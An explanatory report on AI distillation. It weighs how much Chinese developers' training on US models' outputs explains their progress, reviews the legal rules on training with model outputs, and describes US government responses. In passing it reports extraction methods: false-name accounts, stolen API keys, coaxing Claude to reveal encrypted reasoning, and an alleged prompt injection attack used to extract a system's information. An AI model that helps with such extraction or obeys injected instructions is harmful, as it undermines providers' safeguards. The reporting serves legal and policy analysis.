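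Researchers who study reasoning traces can examine the full traces of open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1, but the findings may not apply to Claude or GPT. To check whether a closed model's stated reasons match its actions, an outside researcher needs either the provider's cooperation or the extraction techniques the provider is trying to block.

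## How far distillation explains rivals' progress, from documents, interviews and release dates

A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese AI models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both views come from unnamed sources in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Account records can't settle the dispute, because they show what Chinese companies collected from models such as Claude but not how much that material improved their own models.

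### The Reuters review

For the same story, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents. It concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, to help train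 a smaller model to organize such work.

GPT-4o was nearly two years old by then, and DeepSeek's R1 had easily beaten it at mathematics a year earlier, so the Meituan example is weak evidence that Chinese developers depend on the newest American models. A former Alibaba engineer gave Reuters a simpler motive: a team short of computing power can pay once for the answer to a hard question and reuse it many times.

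The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for Chinese manufacturers, but they don't instruct companies to distill American models. Reuters had earlier reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had also trained systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

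A collection of documents like this can show that distillation is common, but not how much weaker Chinese models would be without it. A company that had built its best model on a rival's outputs would also have little reason to disclose it.

### The benchmark gap over time

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank that works on technology and national security, examined the question in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). The study combines Anthropic's published accusations, evidence of Chinese state bodies using the accused companies' models, and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges more than 50 benchmarks into one scale. Its exchange counts come from Anthropic's February and June disclosures, so they leave out the much larger figures from September.

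On the index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023. The lead shrank to about 3 points in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP also cites later scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

These dates don't fit well with the idea that the reported campaigns closed the gap. US agencies trace the campaigns back to at least late 2024, when most of the 16 months of narrowing had already passed. The gap then widened while the campaigns were, according to the agencies, under way. But the dates don't rule distillation out. Developers were training on ChatGPT's answers by 2023, and some early distillation probably went unreported. American companies may also have improved so quickly in 2025 that the gap grew despite distillation. SCSP itself warns that "convergence does not establish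 causation" and credits Chinese companies with real engineering gains.

Epoch AI also measures the gap in time, and found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that such figures usually measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's current level. They don't show how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, which matters more if distillation becomes harder. The measured gap also jumps with each release, because progress is only visible when companies release models.

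SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* would lead us to expect the gap between leading companies and their competitors to shrink and grow. In its account, a leading company makes an advance, such as reasoning models or agents, and pulls ahead. Competitors then work out what it did and catch up. Distillation speeds this up, but so do published papers and researchers who take what they know to new jobs.

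Release dates are also useful for testing particular accusations. The US agencies say Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was public only from June 9 to 12, 2026, and again from July 1. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was discussing what Kimi K3 meant for American policy by July 17, so Moonshot had less than three weeks of access to the public version of Fable 5 before releasing Kimi K3. That is long enough to collect a useful fine-tuning dataset but too short to have shaped the pre-training of a very large model. Axios also mentions the smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips as another source of Chinese progress.

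### Whether the heaviest users have the best models

The number of exchanges does not appear to determine how good a student model becomes. Anthropic attributed more than six times as many exchanges to Alibaba as to Moonshot between May and July 2026, yet SCSP uses Moonshot's Kimi K3, not an Alibaba model, for its latest comparison with the American frontier. In Anthropic's February figures, MiniMax had nearly four times Moonshot's total and more than 80 times DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek had come within about 3 points of the American lead a year earlier.

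This test is crude, partly because Alibaba could not have used most of its exchanges in time for a model released by July. The counts also cover only exchanges with Claude, and DeepSeek allegedly used OpenAI's models too. The companies differ in computing power and in the quality of their base models as well. Still, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to which company has the best model.

Comparing companies that distill American models with companies that don't would be more useful. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* objects that Americans talk about all of China distilling when Anthropic had accused only three of its many AI companies. A strong model from one of the others would be good evidence that distillation isn't essential. But Anthropic and the US agencies have since named eight companies between them, and they did not accuse Z.ai until September, so a company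 that hasn't been accused may still have trained on American models' outputs.

### Estimates of distillation's contribution

The most careful independent estimate comes from Epoch AI, which asked how much of a tenfold disadvantage in computing power distillation could offset. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI looked at cases where a distilled model did well for its size or its training data. Qwen models distilled from R1 reached scores on science questions that would otherwise have taken several times as much pre-training computation, and the apparent reduction was far larger in mathematics. The open model Olmo 3 beat comparable models while using a sixth as much training text, but distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold reduction. Epoch AI's "weak" guess is that distillation reduces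 the computing power a company needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

That range is too wide to tell us whether distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Savings in computing power multiply, so we can compare them using logarithms:

share of the disadvantage offset = log(saving) / log(disadvantage)

On a logarithmic scale, a twofold saving offsets 30% of a tenfold disadvantage, a threefold saving 48% and a fivefold saving 70%. A fivefold saving would support the US official's claim, while a twofold saving would support the two people who disputed it.

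Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, is more skeptical. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his response to Anthropic's February accusations, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which would mean Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model but would not call it a "crucial factor". He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Anthropic has since attributed more than 12 million exchanges over two weeks to DeepSeek, so that part of his assessment is out of date.

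Lambert is doubtful mainly because reinforcement learning still needs the student's own attempts. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the American AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that outputs from other models mostly give a student a good starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. A company cut off from American models could hire Chinese experts to write examples, which would cost more, or train its model on the model's own best attempts. According to the essay, the real bottlenecks are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and checking its answers reliably.

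This argument is weaker because companies can also use a rival's model to work on those bottlenecks, as Alibaba and Z.ai reportedly did with Claude. A student model that learns only from its own attempts may still benefit a good deal from the model that set the tasks. The essay is more convincing when it argues that buying answers has limited value.

According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), DeepSeek's own researchers calculated in October that their lag behind the best American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 if they lost all access to distillation. That would make distillation worth three to six months. But this is a second-hand account of an internal estimate, and news outlets disagree about what it covers. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026)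 links a nine-month lag to export controls and Chinese chips as well as the crackdown on distillation.

Even if the figure of three to six months is accurate, it does not show that distillation was the main cause of Chinese progress. Without DeepSeek's engineers, the lag would presumably be much longer than nine months, because a company needs skilled people and a strong base model to make good use of a teacher model. When two factors depend on each other, removing either one can undo most of the progress, so their shares don't have to add up to 100%. The US official and the people who disagree could therefore both be right about the effect of removing one factor.

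Distillation is only one of the ways American work reaches Chinese developers. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) also list smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and the everyday use of American models for work. They single out distillation partly because they think it is unusually fixable, which is a good reason to work on it but not evidence that it has the largest effect.

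### American companies that use others' models

China's commerce ministry says some American companies have disclosed distilling "a large number" of Chinese models, though its statement, as reported by Xinhua, names none of them. The Zyphra developer's essay says Zyphra prefers distilling from models to paying human experts because it is vastly cheaper, but does not say which models it uses. Lambert writes that American academics and open-model developers worried for years about whether training on a provider's outputs broke its terms. By his account, the worry faded in 2024, and no provider has taken action against a smaller developer.

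Other American companies use Chinese models more directly. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. These developers start from a model's parameters instead of training on its outputs, so this isn't distillation, and it doesn't involve getting around access controls. But it can have a similar effect. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* describes capabilities allegedly passing from American models to Chinese open-weight ones, which American companies then lawfully build on.

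Epoch AI points out, however, that a technique closes a gap only if it helps the followers more than the leaders. A company with the strongest model has less to learn from weaker ones, and it can distill its own unreleased models anyway. Distillation by American companies therefore weakens the claim that Chinese companies are doing something unusual, but it doesn't show that distillation has little effect on the gap.

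### Autumn 2026 as a natural experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their controls in the second half of 2026, which created a rough test of whether Chinese companies depended heavily on distillation. If they did, their progress should have slowed.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 31 | Anthropic's check against edited conversations begins to apply to new accounts |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
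| October 17 | DeepSeek releases V4.1-Flash 1017 |
| Late October | Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| November 19 | US rule on overseas computing power takes effect |
| November 23 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.4 |
| November 26 | Reuters reports that Z.ai's larger GLM-5.5 is late |

There was no immediate slowdown, perhaps because the companies found another model to distill. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot relied on GPT-6 Astra, and Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) names V4.1-Flash 1017 and Kimi K3.1 Pro as the models that benefited. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), this followed Anthropic's new safeguards. If the reports are right, DeepSeek took about six weeks from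 gaining access to GPT-6 Astra to releasing a model trained on its outputs. By late November, Moonshot had reportedly moved on to Google's and Meta's models. The test therefore shows the effect of making distillation harder rather than stopping it.

The clearest sign of a slowdown is that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5. One person told Reuters that this was partly because of better safeguards against distillation. According to another Reuters story, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), Z.ai had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the same person said the new US rule could delay the release to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

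The rule closes a gap in the export controls. Chinese companies can't easily import advanced Nvidia chips, but they could rent them in other countries. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* that suppliers now need an export license if a data center outside the United States gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Washington announced the rule only three days before it took effect, so it probably didn't cause Z.ai to miss a November release, which makes the safeguards a more plausible cause of the first part of the delay. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the model on which Z.ai built GLM-5.4, and training a much larger model often takes longer than planned. The model's size may therefore have contributed too, which is consistent with the word "partly" in the Reuters quote.

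Moonshot's case is harder to interpret. The safeguards reportedly slowed the company's work, but the delay it has estimated would come from losing access to chips. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, which would put Kimi K4 in the middle of 2027. It has already cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The News International. Cornelißen notes that overseas Nvidia chips were reportedly decisive in developing Kimi K3.

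From now on, the two causes will be even harder to separate because each makes the other worse. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since a company that can't get enough chips can pay for answers generated on someone else's. A company that loses its rented chips will want more of those answers just as they become harder to get, and one that loses access to the answers will need more chips to produce its own data. A late release in 2027 could result from either loss or both.

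Comparing companies could help separate the effects of the safeguards and the chip rule. Constantin reports that Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center with Chinese chips. Assuming both relied equally on distillation, they should fall behind by similar amounts if the safeguards are the main problem, and Moonshot should fall further behind if the chip rule is. The comparison is imperfect because Reuters' source expects the rule to delay Z.ai as well. If researchers could identify a company that rented chips abroad but had never used American models' outputs, it would show the effect of the rule alone.

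Test scores would also help distinguish the effects of losing access to Claude from those of a chip shortage. Distillers mostly wanted Claude's help with programming and agent tasks, so losing it should hurt those abilities more than general knowledge. A chip shortage should instead lead to smaller models, fewer experiments and slower progress in all areas. Providers could publish weekly estimates of the tokens each company collected, which researchers could compare with the dates and scores of its later models. The best evidence would come if the companies themselves trained the same base model with and without the disputed data and recorded how much computing power each version needed to reach the same scores.

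## What contracts and existing law say about training on outputs

To get a court to stop unauthorized distillation or award damages for it, a provider has to show that the distiller violated one of the provider's legal rights. The most obvious source of such a right is the provider's contract with the customer. But Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that courts may refuse to enforce bans on using outputs to train competing models, largely because providers probably don't own the text they are trying to control.

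### What the terms allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let customers own the text they receive. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect for individual users on January 1, gives the user "all our right, title, and interest, if any" in the output. The words "if any" cover the possibility that OpenAI has no rights to give. The document also forbids users to extract output automatically or to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

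Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid business customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* gives their effective date as June 17, 2025. This ban is broader than OpenAI's because it covers products as well as models. A start-up that used Claude to help build a competing coding assistant could break the ban without training a model. ConductAtlas reproduces the full clause, which has an exception for conduct "expressly approved by Anthropic". The exception comes directly after a ban on reselling Claude, so it isn't clear whether it also applies to training competing models.

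In March 2023, Google prohibited customers from using its generative AI service to develop any machine learning models. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* later narrowed this ban to models that compete with its services, and also prohibited attempts to extract or replicate the underlying model. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service* lists developing competing models among the uses that Google still bars.

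An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover the API, made two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organize data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell those models, and they could fine-tune OpenAI's own models. The second exception is becoming less useful as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service.

Developers of open-weight models also differ on whether others may train on their models' outputs. Meta's July 2023 license for Llama 2 prohibited using the model's outputs to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. Meta dropped this ban a year later with Llama 3.1, but required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derivative model's name. DeepSeek released R1 under the permissive MIT License and said that others may distill it. Stability AI's license for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which Henderson and Lemley quote, prohibits using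 the model's outputs to create or improve any other foundational generative model.

### Three cases

Suppose a company wants to sort its own customers' emails, a university wants to release a chat model that anyone can download, and a start-up wants to sell a rival to ChatGPT. Each wants to train its model on a teacher model's answers. The table shows whether various terms, as worded, would allow each use.

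| Terms | Internal email classifier | University's open model | Rival chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms (older version) | Yes | Only if it does not compete | No |
| Anthropic, commercial terms (June 2025) | Yes | Only if it does not compete, or possibly with approval | Possibly with approval |
| Google, generative AI terms (March 2023) | No | No | No |
| Google, Gemini API terms (February 2025) | Yes | Only if it does not compete | No |
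| Microsoft, services agreement (July 2024) | Probably not | No | No |
| Meta, Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yes, unless it is a large language model | Only if built on Llama 2 | Only if built on Llama 2 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Yes | Yes, with "Llama" in the name | Yes, with "Llama" in the name |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The email classifier is the easiest case, because a tool for sorting a company's own mail doesn't compete with ChatGPT or Claude. If the company later sold the classifier, OpenAI's exception would no longer apply, and the company would have to argue that the product didn't compete with OpenAI's. Microsoft's terms are stricter because they prohibit using its AI services to improve "any other AI service", whether or not that service competes with Microsoft's.

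The university's case is harder because OpenAI's *Terms of Use* don't define "compete", and a free model could draw users away from ChatGPT without earning any money. OpenAI's *Education Terms* contain the same ban, so an educational purpose isn't enough to exempt the university. To address the ban, Stanford's Alpaca team prohibited commercial use of its model in 2023, but OpenAI's current terms don't guarantee that this would be enough. The university could avoid the problem by using R1 or Llama 3.1 as its teacher.

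OpenAI's and Google's bans clearly cover the start-up. OpenAI's wording also seems to cover more than training on answers, since a company that uses ChatGPT to grade its model's work or clean its data is arguably using the output to develop a model.

### Breach of contract

A distiller with its own account would have trouble denying that it had a contract, because most US courts enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept and often enforce terms displayed clearly next to a sign-in button. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, does not enforce terms that merely appear somewhere on a site.

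A contract binds only the parties to it. A company that buys access from a reseller, or a developer who downloads a public dataset of Claude's answers, may never have accepted the provider's terms. Henderson and Lemley suggest that even a customer who runs queries for a distiller would probably not break those terms, because AI companies generally let customers share outputs. Under Anthropic's current terms, however, the reseller would be in breach, because customers may not resell access without approval or support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. But a reseller operating under false names is hard to find and may have little money.

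Anthropic could also sue the buyer for inducing the reseller to break its contract. It would need evidence that the buyer knew about the terms, which would be hard to deny if the buyer had been caught disguising its traffic.

A provider faces an objection from copyright law even when it enforces its terms of service against its own customer. Congress decided what authors may control and left everything else free to copy. Contract law is state law, and federal law overrides, or "preempts", state rights that are equivalent to copyright. If a provider can't own its model's answers under copyright law, a customer who trains another model on them can argue that the terms of service shouldn't give the provider similar control.

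US courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides contract terms that restrict copying. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that a contract restricts only the parties who agreed to it, while copyright restricts everyone, so the two rights are not equivalent. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a contract claim by a website that accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. The website didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its terms restricted copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley call this "almost exactly the same scenario" as distillation. But Google allegedly displayed the transcriptions themselves, while a distiller uses the answers to train a model and need not publish any of them. A provider could argue that its ban concerns competition rather than copying, but that would expose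 the ban to a challenge under competition law.

Under a related doctrine, courts consider whether enforcing a contract would frustrate the purposes of copyright law. Judge William Alsup applied it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), in which the social media company X sued a business that had collected and sold public posts. He ruled against X because it had only a license to its users' posts and no right to exclude others from them, and because its terms would have overridden fair use and removed material from the public domain. Guy Rub, a law professor, welcomed the approach in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's law blog.

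This second doctrine may matter more to OpenAI, whose terms choose California law and San Francisco courts. Rub notes that the Ninth Circuit has often rejected the simpler argument that a contract right is equivalent to copyright, so a distiller sued there would probably rely on Alsup's reasoning. Alsup also distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies. A ban in a negotiated agreement with a large API customer would therefore be safer than the same ban in standard terms.

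A provider that won its case might still not recover much. It would have to prove its losses, and the distiller has already paid for every token. The older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. At the price estimated earlier, a customer that bought 800,000 answers and nothing else would owe at most about $160,000, but the limit doesn't apply to willful misconduct, which would include most organized distillation. An order to stop using the outputs could be more valuable than damages, and OpenAI's terms allow OpenAI to seek one in court, although most other disputes must go to private arbitration.

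### Copyright

Copyright would be a stronger right than contract because it binds everyone, including a reseller's customers. But US law requires a human author. In March 2023, the US Copyright Office gave the example of a user who asks an AI system for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The system determines the rhymes, words and structure, so the poem has no copyright. If a person's creative contribution did qualify for protection, the customer would probably own the copyright, not the provider.

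Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks whether distillation is theft or just learning if nobody owns the outputs. Under copyright law, a provider would have great difficulty showing that it is theft. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the outputs to the customer, although Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. A distiller who broke those terms would not receive Anthropic's rights, but that helps Anthropic only if it had any to begin with.

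A company that distills a model through an API never copies the model's parameters, which weakens any claim that the student copies the model itself. Henderson and Lemley think the parameters are probably not protected by copyright either, since an automated process sets them and they work more like a procedure than an expression.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, has the same weakness. It doesn't protect locks on material without copyright, so it doesn't cover distillers who got Claude to print its encrypted reasoning, which is also machine-written text. The Copyright Office has also said that getting around a model's safety guardrails is not circumvention under the act.

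### Trade secrets

Trade-secret law doesn't require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the litigator Sarah Tishler writes that a leading model's parameters and training methods easily qualify. It is less clear whether answers the provider sells to the public can qualify, or whether collecting them in bulk is illegal.

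US law allows competitors to discover a trade secret by reverse engineering, such as buying a machine and taking it apart. It prohibits acquiring one by "improper means", which include theft and misrepresentation. A distiller can argue that it reverse engineered the product by buying access and studying how it behaved. The provider can reply that it never put the model itself on sale, and that the distiller reconstructed abilities the provider had deliberately released only one answer at a time.

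The most useful precedent for providers is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website in four days. Each quote was public, but the Eleventh Circuit held that taking so many by machine could still be improper, because no human could have done it. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this reasoning to distillation.

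The scale is comparable. Compulife's website gave out almost 11 million quotes a day, while Alibaba's alleged traffic to Claude peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges. But two differences help the distiller. First, Compulife's quotes came from an existing secret database, which the defendants could partly reproduce by collecting enough quotes, whereas Claude's answers don't come from a stored collection. Second, Compulife offered its website to people looking up quotes by hand, while an API exists so that software can send requests automatically. High volume alone is therefore weaker evidence of impropriety against an API customer.

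False identities and stolen API keys strengthen the provider's case, because they look much more like misrepresentation and theft than like reverse engineering. The strongest claim would probably concern hidden reasoning traces. Anthropic encrypts them and OpenAI withholds them, so both can point to specific information that they tried to keep secret and that distillers extracted by trickery. A claim over ordinary answers would be weaker, since the provider sells those to anyone.

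It is less clear whether breaking the terms of service itself counts as improper means. Henderson and Lemley see a strong policy argument against letting a company's standard terms take away the public's right to reverse engineer. Tishler considers the question open.

Proof would also be difficult, because a company could say it had used the teacher's answers only to check its own model, and the provider's logs might look the same either way. Tishler also describes a start-up that builds on an open-weight model without knowing it was distilled from someone else's. Trade-secret law can apply to people who "had reason to know" that someone had taken a secret improperly. Public accusations such as Anthropic's don't prove that this happened, but they could make it harder for later users of Qwen or Kimi models to claim they had no reason to suspect it.

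### Computer-fraud law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorization, and allows victims to sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access don't violate the act merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. So a customer who distills a model through their own valid account probably breaches only their contract with the provider.

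The methods that Anthropic and the US agencies describe are different from each other in this respect:

- A stolen API key gives the provider its best case, since neither the provider nor the key's owner has allowed the access.
- An account opened under a false name is less certain. The provider did grant access, but only because the applicant lied.
- A company that returns under new names after a ban resembles the defendant in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which the Ninth Circuit held liable for continuing to access Facebook after the company had told it to stop.

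A recent case concerns who accesses a computer when one party acts through another. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts, allegedly without identifying itself as an AI agent. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that a district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on August 4. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), on the facts of that case, the user, not the AI tool, was accessing Amazon.

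That doesn't necessarily help a distiller. Perplexity's customers had genuine Amazon accounts, while a reseller's customers usually have no account with the provider. The court's reasoning could even help a provider argue that the company sending the prompts is the one accessing Claude, using the reseller's software as a tool. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Goldman's blog, notes that the ruling also left *Power Ventures* in place.

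Under an older claim, trespass to chattels, a provider can sue over unwanted traffic as interference with its property. The California Supreme Court limited the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) to cases where the property itself suffers harm. X got such a claim past an early stage in 2024 by alleging that scraping had caused server failures. An AI provider that charges for every token would have difficulty showing similar harm from paid requests, but less difficulty if the requests were bought with stolen payment cards.

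### Competition law as a limit on the bans

A company can generally choose its customers, and US courts have rejected arguments that antitrust law gives a business the right to another company's data. Courts are more critical of a company that requires customers to agree not to compete with it. In *Crowder v. LinkedIn* (2024), a judge refused to dismiss a complaint that LinkedIn gave better API access to companies that signed such agreements. Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on competing models are more vulnerable than ordinary refusals to serve a customer.

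If a provider relied on copyright, a distiller could also accuse it of misusing that right. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a court refused to enforce a software copyright because the license prohibited customers from developing competing software for 99 years.

An antitrust challenge would still be difficult, because the challenger would usually have to show that the provider had market power and that the ban harmed competition as a whole. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another, and R1's license lets newcomers freely distill at least one reasoning model. The case would be stronger if the models that newcomers may distill fell far behind the models whose terms prohibit it.

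Competition law can also help a provider. In February 2025 Melissa Holyoak, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, said DeepSeek had competed unfairly by training on outputs in violation of OpenAI's policies. Her statement was not a ruling. Private claims of unfair competition face the same copyright objection as contract claims.

Some scholars want to discourage overreaching terms more directly. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) discusses voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies that accumulate unenforceable ones. A ban on training on outputs can deter a cautious university even if no court would uphold it, while a company already using false accounts will probably ignore it.

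### The European Union and China

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* also leave ownership of outputs to the user and, according to ConductAtlas, contain the same ban on developing competing models. Unlike US law, the EU's 1996 Database Directive protects substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting data, even when the data has no copyright. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004 that investment in creating data doesn't count, so this protection fits a model's newly written answers poorly.

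The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive allows people to study and test products unless they have a valid legal duty to limit what they acquire. A provider can therefore argue more easily than under US law that its contract removes the right to reverse engineer, but it would still have to show that the contract was valid and bound the distiller.

Chinese law may recognize more rights in AI output. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that the person who wrote and refined the prompts for an AI-generated image owned the copyright in it. That reasoning would probably make a distiller, rather than the provider, the owner of the answers it requested. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, is more promising for providers. It prohibits businesses from using fraud, or getting around technical controls, to obtain data that another business lawfully holds. It is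 unclear how a Chinese court would treat such a claim from an American company that refuses to serve Chinese customers.

### Lawsuits so far

Henderson and Lemley reported in 2025 that no model developer had sought damages or a court order to enforce such terms, though some had closed accounts. In 2026, Tishler found no published decision directly about distillation.

The closest case involves a smaller company, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI system for doctors. In February 2025 it sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical for breach of contract and misappropriation of trade secrets. According to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law, OpenEvidence alleges that Pathway used a "prompt injection attack" (input written to make a model disregard its instructions) to extract information from the system. That is closer to extracting hidden reasoning than to training on ordinary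 answers, so even a ruling for OpenEvidence would not settle whether ordinary distillation is lawful.

A dispute between the legal research companies Fastcase and Alexi concerns a negotiated license, the kind of contract that Alsup distinguished from mass-market terms. Fastcase licensed data to Alexi, later accused it of using the data to build a competing AI product, and ended the license. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Alexi denied any breach and argued that the agreement was never meant to prevent this use. The dispute shows the value of naming AI training explicitly in a contract, but the license covered Fastcase's own data, not a model's outputs.

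OpenAI also appears to have had an opportunity to sue an American competitor. In *Musk v. Altman*, a case about OpenAI's charitable origins, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. He said that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice. xAI would be easier to sue in a US court than a reseller using a false name or a Chinese company with few American assets. Even with Musk's testimony, OpenAI would have to prove which outputs xAI had used, under what terms and for what purpose.

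AI companies sue one another over trade secrets. xAI's suit against OpenAI, which was not about distillation, ended in dismissal in June 2026, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. A developer that sued over distillation would face an additional risk because, as Henderson and Lemley point out, leading developers train on material scraped from other people's websites, sometimes against those sites' terms. Winning could strengthen the website owners' claims against these developers, and losing could establish that the developers' own bans on training on outputs are unenforceable. A provider can close an account without either risk and without first proving its case in court.

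## Government measures and proposals

Lawsuits are slow and risky for providers, and many of the companies they accuse of unauthorized distillation are in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The US government can restrict exports to a company, freeze its property and warn other governments about it, without waiting for a provider to sue. In 2026 the White House set out a policy on distillation and members of Congress introduced at least four bills on it, but none had become law by early December.

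### The White House memorandum

On April 23, 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. It attributes "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to foreign entities based mainly in China, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memorandum commits the administration to telling American AI companies who is distilling their models and how, helping the companies coordinate, and developing best practices with them. The administration also promises to "explore" ways to hold the foreign actors accountable, but the memorandum imposes no penalties.

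*AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), welcomes the White House memorandum's recognition that distillation has legitimate uses, including making open-weight models. But it criticizes the memorandum for ignoring advanced chips, both those exported to China and those that Chinese companies rent abroad, because a company needs computing power to use the answers it collects. The November rule on overseas computing power has since dealt with part of that concern. IAPS also objects that the White House didn't specify which legal powers it would use against distillers or how it would enforce them.

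The government has done more to share information about distillation than to hold distillers accountable. In September, the joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI described the distillers' methods and recommended defenses. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that a senior White House official publicly accused Moonshot in July. Naming a company may embarrass it, but if later news reports are right, Moonshot went on to distill OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's models that autumn.

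### What Congress would punish

The most advanced of the bills is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, or H.R. 8283, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on April 15. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 after a session on April 22. The bill targets what it calls a "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to replicate, develop, train or improve another AI model. The extraction must also meet at least one of three conditions:

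- It gets around access controls, identity checks or regional limits.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials.
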